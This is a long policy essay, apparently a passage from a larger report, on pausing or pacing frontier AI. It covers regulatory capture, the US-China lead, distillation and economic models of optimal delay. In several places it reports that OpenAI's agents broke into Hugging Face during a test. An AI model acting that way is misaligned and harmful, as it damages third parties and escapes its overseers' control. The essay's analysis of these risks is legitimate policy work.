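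The policy writer Anton Leicht makes a different objection in "Press Play To Continue". He thinks AI development is going fairly well, so stopping now would probably mean restarting under worse conditions. According to a critical reply, *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, he cites the small amount of unused compute, the number of competing developers and the democracies' control of the chip supply chain. A pause would increase the amount of unused compute and could easily weaken the other two advantages.

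The critic says that Leicht treats a pause as a new random draw from a fixed set of possible futures. If it were, it would make sense to keep the present conditions whenever they were better than average. But governments can change the conditions during a pause, for example by training inspectors or agreeing on tests. Conditions may also change without a pause, because one lab could pull far ahead of the others. Leicht's argument is strongest against a pause with no planned use.

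He also doubts that politicians would design a good pause. He thinks the idea appeals mainly to the radical wings of both parties, who care more about other problems, so their version would leave out measures such as export controls on chips. A comment on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* points out that the data-centre moratorium bill does restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. He may still be right that politicians would design a pause badly, since the bill does not restrict existing data centres.

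### Who gains from the rules

Critics of Amodei's November essay complained more about power than about lost progress. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who called the proposal "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He argues that nobody would control the officials who could switch off AI models, and that rules written for companies that can afford many lawyers would let those companies shut out everyone else.

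The second complaint is regulatory capture. The New Indian Express traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. President Trump had asked when business leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them, and Stigler would have answered that they seek rules that bankrupt their competitors. Tech Trenches applies this argument to Anthropic, which raised $81 billion by selling shares in November and can easily pay for tests and evaluators, while a newcomer would face the same costs with far less money.

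Compliance costs are a smaller barrier than this suggests, because a newcomer already has to spend so much on computing. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Another $10 million for audits would add about 7%, which is a burden but hardly enough to stop a company that can raise $140 million.

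A legal waiting period might even help challengers if it covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day wait does, because it would hold back the leader while others caught up. A wait that applied to every model from every large lab would tend to preserve their current order. Amodei says American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could easily decide who is ahead.

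Tech Trenches has better evidence of regulatory capture in a leaked bill, made public in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Only the Commerce Department could have sought to halt a model, and it would have had to convince a federal judge of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure, testing and incident reports. Anthropic said within days that it would change the part about the states, and in his November essay Amodei calls for a tougher regulator and for letting states go further.

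The leaked draft would have satisfied Le Pogam's first complaint rather well, because a judge would have reviewed every attempt by officials to halt a model. It would also have made the regulator weak, since an agency that must prove imminent mass harm may be too late to stop a model. But letting an agency act on suspicion gives it power it can abuse. Courts, public reasons for each decision and time limits on emergency orders would reduce this problem but not remove it. Officials would still have some power without new rules, since Anthropic has already had to suspend two models under existing export controls.

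Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, worry about rules that would require them to monitor how people use a model or to take it back, because they can't do either once it has been downloaded. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which has released many such models, told the labs to police themselves without a "cartel", according to Freedom Bunker. The AI executive Maya Mikhailov said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* (2026) that a slowdown would invite regulation of open-weight and Chinese models, which undercut the labs' prices.

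A cost threshold high enough to exempt most open models goes out of date as training gets cheaper. Buterin thought that California's failed safety bill SB 1047 would spare smaller open developers, since it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek then reported training a very strong model for about $6 million. A regulator who wants to keep covering strong models has to lower the threshold, and the rules will eventually apply to developers who can't afford a lawyer.

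People who oppose concentrated power can still favour delay. Buterin asked users on three platforms whether they would prefer a ten-year delay in advanced AI or a monopoly over it by a company, a government or an international body. Delay won all nine small polls, seven of them by at least two to one. His audience is not typical of the public, but the result fits the sensible view that a limit that binds everyone may concentrate power less than licences for a favoured few.

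### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of the debate over slowing down is misdirected. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. It distinguishes between developing AI methods, building products on them, and people and organisations learning to use those products. It argues that this last stage has to be slow even if methods improve very fast, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so society has time to adapt without limiting what models can do.

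Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can make a model safe by working on the model alone. An accountant and a fraudster might both ask for a polite email about an unpaid bill, and the model usually can't tell which of them is asking. A spam filter or a bank's security check has a much better chance of stopping the fraud. They therefore put most of their trust in resilience, the ability of institutions to resist attacks and recover from them. They think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those few to avoid mistakes.

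For harms such as biased hiring, this argument is very persuasive. Adoption surveys also support the claim that change is slow. PYMNTS quotes Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, who expects labs to slow down on their own because it makes economic sense to improve models only as fast as customers can absorb them.

The events of 2026 are harder for the theory to explain. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any organisation had adopted them, so safeguards at the point of use came too late. Better-secured networks would have helped, which is consistent with the theory. But relying on resilience is much less reassuring when the threat is a new pathogen rather than a hacked website.

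Slow adoption also offers the least protection in AI research. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because they have regulators, old computers and patients who can sue, but an AI lab can use its new model the day it finishes training. Anthropic handed much more of its research to Claude within months. Customer demand doesn't set the pace of AI research either. Mint describes a common belief that the first lab to build a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead. Mint doubts that the lead would last more than a month or two, but a lab that holds this belief won't wait for slower customers, such as banks, to adopt AI.

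### Politics, money and motives

Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" when he rejected the September calls for pacing. Altman answered indirectly that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize, Alberto reports. Trump's main argument concerns China, and whether it holds depends on how quickly China could catch up. His adviser David Sacks argued that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he thinks frontier AI could end humanity. This may be a good reason for Amodei to resign, but it has no bearing on whether he is right about the danger.

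Countries behind the frontier have their own reason to refuse a pause. Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that the Indian government sees no need to pause because India is not at the frontier and mostly works on models for its own languages and public services. A pause on frontier models would probably not affect this work. By July the government had allocated 9.3 million hours of chip time. On the same assumption of 400 trillion useful operations a second, this is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly an eighth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a single model. India would have more reason to object if a temporary pause became a permanent ban on catching up.

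Many opponents of a slowdown have money at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded a company that designs AI chips. Ravi Kumar S (2026), who wrote *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* for TIME, is chief executive of Cognizant, an IT-services company that sells AI projects to other businesses. His financial interest is less clear than Andreessen's, because slower development of frontier AI would also give Cognizant's clients time to buy help with the models they have.

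Supporters of slowing down have interests too. Mikhailov told PYMNTS that labs spend billions on training while most of their business customers use far less than the newest models can do, so a slowdown would let labs earn more from existing models just as they sell shares to the public. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings this year have tended to come close to a product launch or a fundraising, though it admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. The timing could be coincidence, since a company that launches products all year will publish most of its essays near a launch.

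In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed the July letter because he agrees with it, and that the other signatories he knows are sincere. He is probably right, but regulatory capture does not require dishonesty. A company can sincerely believe in a rule that suits it, and its lobbyists will then work hardest for that rule. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* goes further and treats effective accelerationism and its rival effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much early work on AI safety, as thin philosophical cover for Silicon Valley's usual impulses. That may explain why the ideas became popular with investors, but it doesn't help estimate how large a compute overhang would be.

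Money has more influence on which arguments reach Congress. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation. An early target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger rules. Brockman, who put money into Leading the Future, has since signed OpenAI's November statement calling for limits on superintelligence.

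## Whether China would overtake the United States

Trump's main objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes his former AI adviser David Sacks as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Amodei accepts part of this. In his September essay, cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because beyond that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

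The full argument is that if the United States slows and China does not, the most powerful AI will belong to a government that its rivals trust less and that may be less careful. It depends on five claims:

1. China would not slow down too, by choice or by agreement.
2. Chinese labs could keep up their present speed without newer American models to learn from.
3. The slowdown would use up the whole American lead.
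4. Losing the lead, even for a few months, would do lasting harm.
5. China would handle the most capable AI worse than the United States would.

Researchers have quantified the lead and how much Chinese labs gain from following American ones. The other claims rest mostly on judgment.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Any single comparison is rough because the scores are imprecise. A model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 145.3, but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 141.9 to 148.4. That range equals more than five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

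Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the lead. In a December 2026 analysis of how a slowdown would affect Chinese AI, the newsletter ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The author would add about two months to the lead.

Some evidence also suggests that the gap is closing. In the summer of 2026 NDTV reported a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap as effectively closed, and suggests that a Chinese lab could soon top a major leaderboard.

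Stanford's claim is the strongest on the other side, but it seems to rely heavily on Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the March 2026 ratings as 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one, a difference of 2.7%. On Arena's scale, users comparing the two would choose the American model about 56% of the time. Voters can judge a short answer much more easily than a week of programming, so Chinese models could nearly match American ones on Arena and still be several months behind on hard tasks.

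Forecasts of parity have also been wrong. In April 2025, Heim predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that China would probably catch up that year. In December, Epoch gave DeepSeek's latest model 144.6 points and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154.0, which put DeepSeek about eight months behind. By November 2026 the trend may have turned in America's favour. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese labs lose access to chips and American models.

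### How followers keep up

ChinaTalk's analysis builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The top American labs have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, this advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about six and a half of those months.

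In distillation, a lab trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a huge number of questions. American labs now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, and a trailing lab can copy the solutions their models find much more cheaply. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

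Nobody knows precisely how much this helps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is fairly harmless processing of existing data, and that the campaigns Anthropic described had very mixed effects. Chinese labs also develop their own techniques. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan cited a DeepSeek design that cuts the computing and memory a model needs, which other Chinese labs have since adopted. The institute had little experimental evidence, and some of what it credits to distillation may come from such inventions.

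ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A lab a few months behind can also buy training data after the price has fallen, use methods that others have already proved, hire people who have heard about them, or steal a model's weights. Much of this help would disappear if the leader slowed down, which matters more for the argument about pacing than the exact mix.

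Another line of research gives a similar result for compute alone. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every two to three months. A lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would therefore have to wait for four halvings, or roughly eight to twelve months, to match the leader's current ability. That is a little less than 13 months, perhaps because some of the models in the data had already learned from stronger ones.

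### What slowing down would cost

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth three and a quarter. For an American advantage of R times China's compute, the lead in months would be:

lead = 3.25 × log₂(R)

American labs would lose about three months of their lead over China each time they halved their training compute. The effect of distillation is less clear. It might always gain China six and a half months, or it might always cut the American lead in half, in which case it would gain China less time as the lead shrank.

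| American compute kept | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation is worth 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (16 times China's) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half (8 times) | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter (4 times) | 6.5 months | none | 3.3 months |
| An eighth (2 times) | 3.3 months | none | 1.6 months |

American labs could therefore give up half their training compute and probably still be ahead. The table shows "none" rather than a Chinese lead because a lab that copies has trouble overtaking the lab it copies. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to "truly surpass" it.

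A lasting cut in compute takes these months off the American lead only once, provided that compute keeps growing equally fast in both countries. A complete halt reduces the lead much more, because the lead keeps shrinking for as long as the halt lasts. If American labs stopped training, Chinese labs would catch up in about seven months if they could reach the present frontier by copying, and in about 13 if they had to reach it on their own.

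Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law fit easily within the measured lead of seven months. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain is longer than that lead, and two years is longer than even the 13 months that compute alone might provide. Without an agreement, he could get the full two years only if Chinese labs slowed down a lot once they had nobody to follow. Lifland wants many years, which would exceed the lead by even more.

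### What could break the calculation

The calculation assumes a logarithmic relation, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of months. It also assumes that the advantage stays near 16 to 1. If China doubled its compute, the United States would lose the same three months as if American compute had halved. A single failure of enforcement could double China's compute. Heim describes how the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC unknowingly made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, equivalent to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

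A Chinese lab might also find a much more efficient training method and keep it secret. If the method made training 16 times as efficient, it would cancel the whole American advantage until someone in the United States discovered it too. ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect the labs with fewer chips to make such discoveries first, because finding better methods takes many experiments, which require compute. Epoch AI adds that even a lab that learned a rival's methods at once would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving its own models.

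The most worrying possibility is recursive self-improvement in China while American labs obey a limit on it. The American lead of several months could then disappear quickly. Coding is the most important skill for self-improvement, and ChinaTalk thinks it is the skill in which China is closest to the United States. Chinese labs can copy it especially well because they can see which actions an American model takes and test the code it produces. In June, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai predicted that China would have a model equal to Claude Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Anthropic's own acceleration began at around that level of ability. But a lab also needs chips to run many AI researchers, so China's chip shortage would slow self-improvement as well.

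Other supposed Chinese advantages look weaker. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that spare power is no use without advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so labs in both countries train on much the same material.

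### Holding back releases

American labs could instead keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capability inside the labs would grow as fast as before. Delaying releases slows only the followers, whereas a limit on compute also slows the leader directly. The AI Futures Project argues that such a limit would slow the followers indirectly, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

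Suppose that following the leader puts Chinese labs six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American labs hold back every model for an extra six months. Chinese labs would then be learning from models six months older, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen. But if they kept up their pace during those six months, Epoch's method would show the public a gap of one month instead of seven, and a politician could easily conclude that the delay had nearly given China the lead.

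A delay also does nothing about accidents inside a lab, such as the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it would not stop a spy from stealing an unreleased model. It makes the most sense for models that could help outsiders do harm, and much less sense as a way to slow self-improvement.

### Widening the lead

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. One way to protect that lead is to stop distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who collect answers for this purpose. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers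 in China already sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

China does not accept that distillation is wrong in itself. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that Beijing encourages the practice to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. When American officials complained in July, their Chinese counterparts called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no specific commitments.

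Export controls on chips have probably done more to preserve the lead. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chip-making machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024 the United States has also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. American labs have only about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, though, because China gets so many American chips. If better enforcement raised that ratio to 50, the formula above would give a lead of 18 months from compute alone.

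Chinese firms have bought some of these chips legally and smuggled others, but they mostly rent them in foreign data centres. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it. The Commerce Department tightened its rules, including those for overseas data centres, on 16 November 2026. Tom's Hardware says Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has reportedly postponed releases because it can get fewer chips.

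The effect of these controls may not last. CEPA, a think tank, expects them to give American companies only a handful of years' advantage, because China has the talent and resources to develop its own chip industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese firms have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy, as China tries to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. If CEPA is right, the American lead leaves more room for a slowdown now than it will later.

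It is harder to settle what the United States should do with its lead than how large the lead is. 80,000 Hours notes that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad even though he thought every month counted. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, people can use "get ahead first" to justify refusing a slowdown however large the lead is. A government that meant to use its lead could say in advance how many months it was willing to give up.

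### Whether it matters who leads

People who fear China leading in AI have two worries. The first is repression. In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic warns that authoritarian governments could use the best models to automate it, which would be bad even if Chinese engineers were extremely careful. The second is carelessness, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of releasing near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse. But an uncontrollable AI would be just as dangerous if an American lab built it, so winning a reckless race would not protect anyone from that danger.

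It is also unclear how much harm a brief Chinese lead would do. With most technologies, a company that falls three months behind can catch up. A short lead could become permanent if AI systems began improving themselves at an accelerating rate, but that possibility is the main reason for slowing down. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) questions whether the two countries are competing for the same thing, since the United States leads in building bigger and more sophisticated models while China leads in AI for machines in the physical world.

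### What Beijing has said, and the new dialogue

China has not publicly committed to slowing down. When its foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering in September, it was answering an essay that called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" to the world. In the remarks TechRadar quotes, the spokesman condemned "confrontation and malicious competition" but did not mention how fast AI should advance. China may be more open to limits than the exchange suggests, but it has an obvious reason to refuse any agreement that would keep it in second place.

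Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). The two sides are to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

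The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump said both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

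The dialogue with China has barely reached joint testing, which is well short of a slowdown. According to The Times of Israel, Amodei has ranked possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, joint testing before release, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a full pause. He thinks a speed limit would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" and compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent also said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the right restrictions on chips would soon be in place.

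## Formal models of how long to wait

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how long to delay advanced AI by weighing the people who would die during the wait against the catastrophe it might prevent. Their answers range from no delay to more than a century.

### A one-line model

Suppose that launching powerful AI today has a probability p of killing everyone, and that after a year of safety work the probability would be q. Let m be the share of people who die in an ordinary year. If successful AI would put an end to ordinary deaths, people alive today do better by waiting a year when

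(1 − m)(1 − q) > 1 − p

Waiting a year improves a person's odds only if the chance of surviving both the year and the later launch is higher than the chance of surviving a launch now. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population a year. If the risk of launching now, p, is 10%, then the risk after a year's wait, q, must fall below about 9.3%, so a year of safety work has to remove about a fourteenth of the risk. That seems modest, but the share that must be removed grows as the risk shrinks. With p at 1%, q would have to fall to 0.2%, and with p below 0.8%, no amount of progress could justify waiting a full year.

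The formula overstates the number of deaths that waiting would cause, because it assumes that AI would have saved everyone who dies in the meantime. If AI would have saved only a tenth of them, q need only fall below 9.93%. But the formula also leaves out any benefits AI might bring besides longer life, such as higher incomes, which a delay would postpone too.

It also leaves out other dangers that could strike during the wait and that a superintelligent AI might have prevented, such as an engineered pandemic. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks combined.

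Waiting also brings diminishing returns. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year, to 8%, then 6.4%. Each year's work removes less risk than the last, while about the same number of people die each year. The best plan in this example is to wait five years and launch with the risk at 3.3%. This calculation leaves out people not yet born. They would lose everything in an extinction but little from a late launch, so counting them usually lengthens the best wait.

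### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run a technology that makes it richer but might end it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption at a rate g for every year of use, with a yearly probability δ of extinction. The society should keep using it until

v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10. Americans should then run it until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

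How soon they get there depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists call the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a curvature of 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however rich people become.

| Curvature of utility | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
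|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ is 5, which is below 6, so the society should stop at once in all three cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures. The example is useful mainly for showing how two people who agree about AI's benefits could still reach opposite conclusions.

In a second version, the risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI. With a curvature of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in the growth case rises to 29%, because the ceiling on the benefit of wealth does not apply to longer life. The accelerationist case is therefore much stronger if AI will cure diseases than if it will only make people rich.

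Nobody has experienced consumption at 55 times today's American average, so the curvature at that level is a guess. The model also holds the risk fixed, although Jones accepts that safety work might lower it and that delay could then be best. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding safety progress during a pause and growth without AI, both of which weaken the case for taking large risks. An August 2025 update to that work reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause is best.

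### Danger per year and danger per step

Jones compares AI with a risk-free alternative. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a world that already has dangerous technology, where stopping progress is also risky. A country that stopped all progress would still have nuclear weapons, and even a small yearly risk makes disaster nearly certain if it lasts long enough.

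Their argument depends on separating the danger of living with a technology from the danger of advancing to the next one. The economist Li Gan applies this distinction to AI labs. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the total hazard H, before any safety work, in a form equivalent to

H = ∫ h(F) / s(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here F is the level of capability, s(F) is the speed at which developers pass through it, h is the danger per year at that level, and k is the danger of each step upward. Speed appears only in the first term, because going faster means spending less time at each level.

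In a simple example, AI development takes ten steps, each of which adds one point of hazard, and every year along the way adds another half point. The total is 15 points at one step a year, 20 at half that speed, and 12.5 at double speed. If slowing down does nothing to improve safety, it only raises the total. Going at half speed matches the 15 points of one step a year if researchers use the time to halve the hazard of every step.

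Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a second reason to favour growth. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Risk might then follow a Kuznets curve, rising at first and later falling, as pollution has in some countries. Faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

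The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, which Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote alone. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he points out that the model ties risk to how much people consume, but the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. A society can cut its consumption without making a dangerous AI model safer. A commenter under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about that version, adds that fear of a rival can make a country build dangerous technology however rich it is. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that catastrophe might be impossible to prevent if risk grew quickly with the economy and research had sharply diminishing returns.

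The 2024 paper's result is also about a general acceleration of growth that favours no sector, whereas a slowdown of frontier AI would leave vaccines, cybersecurity and alignment research free to advance. The paper is therefore a good argument against stopping all technology, but a much weaker one against slowing a few companies.

### Learning before adopting

Time can also reveal how dangerous a technology is. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly each sector of the economy should adopt a technology whose risks nobody knows at first. In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, society learns about those risks as time passes. The threshold in their online appendix amounts to a rule that a sector should adopt the technology when

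G ≥ μλη × D

G is the sector's gain from using the technology today, and D is the lasting loss if a disaster strikes and the sector cannot return to its old methods. μ is the current belief that the technology is dangerous, λ is how often disasters happen if it is dangerous, and η is the chance that the sector cannot return to its old methods. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so sectors with little to lose adopt first, others follow, and adoption typically speeds up.

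A technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption if the damage is large and grows with the technology's power. A sector that adopts early gains a few years of benefits, but if it gets stuck with a harmful technology, it loses something every year from then on. At a discount rate of 10%, a yearly loss that grows by 2% a year has a present value of 12.5 times its first-year amount, compared with 50 times if it grows by 8%.

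Companies that don't pay for the damage they do to others will adopt AI too quickly. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the economists' tentative remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. This remedy works fairly well for hiring or medicine, where people survive the early failures and can learn from them. It works badly for extinction risks and doesn't work at all for accidents during a lab's own tests. If people learn about the dangers mainly by using a technology, slow adoption would also slow the learning.

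### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make the risk of superintelligence famous, gives many reasons to hurry in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive today, who on average have about 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about another 1,400 years. Launching would then lengthen the average life even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 is 42.

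That figure compares launching now with never launching, and a patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall over time from a starting value p₀ at a rate r. With m₀ as the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ as the rate afterwards, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or immediately, if the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less. The table takes the best waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

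| Assumption | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Extra years of life have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, the safety work is soon finished, and if it is very slow, most people would die before the work made AI much safer.

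Bostrom's death rate may matter more than any of these refinements. He sets m₀ at one in 40, or 2.5% a year, to match the 40 years people have left. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of about 0.8%, which is lower because the world's population is fairly young and most of its deaths are decades away. The lower rate is more accurate for a short wait. Using it in the formula lengthens the 8.1-month wait in the table to nearly 11 years. The right answer is somewhat shorter, since today's population would age during the wait, but it is still measured in years.

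He then drops the assumption that safety research progresses steadily. Once developers have a system as capable as people, researchers can test it directly and perhaps use it in their work, so he expects a burst of safety progress followed by diminishing returns. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that labs should move quickly to that capability and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This assumes developers can safely contain a dangerous system while they study it, which the attack on Hugging Face makes harder to believe.

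He also warns that a short moratorium might never end. If the people in charge are usually neither old nor ill, each new group may prefer to wait a little longer. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a gamble, and giving their interests extra weight would shorten the wait.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader predicted that people would quote it as vague support for speed, although it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means readers should not treat the waits in the table as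 his recommendations.

### The value of one month

Gan's model comes closest to the current proposals for pacing. In it, a lab divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and everything safety researchers learn makes all later models less dangerous. During a pause, the value of an extra month is roughly

sA − w

Here s is the rate at which research reduces later hazards, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model for another month. At the start of Gan's main scenario, s is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so waiting a month reduces total hazard by about 0.117. That month alone would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Late in the scenario, the value of waiting turns negative because the current model is already dangerous and little later hazard remains for research to reduce.

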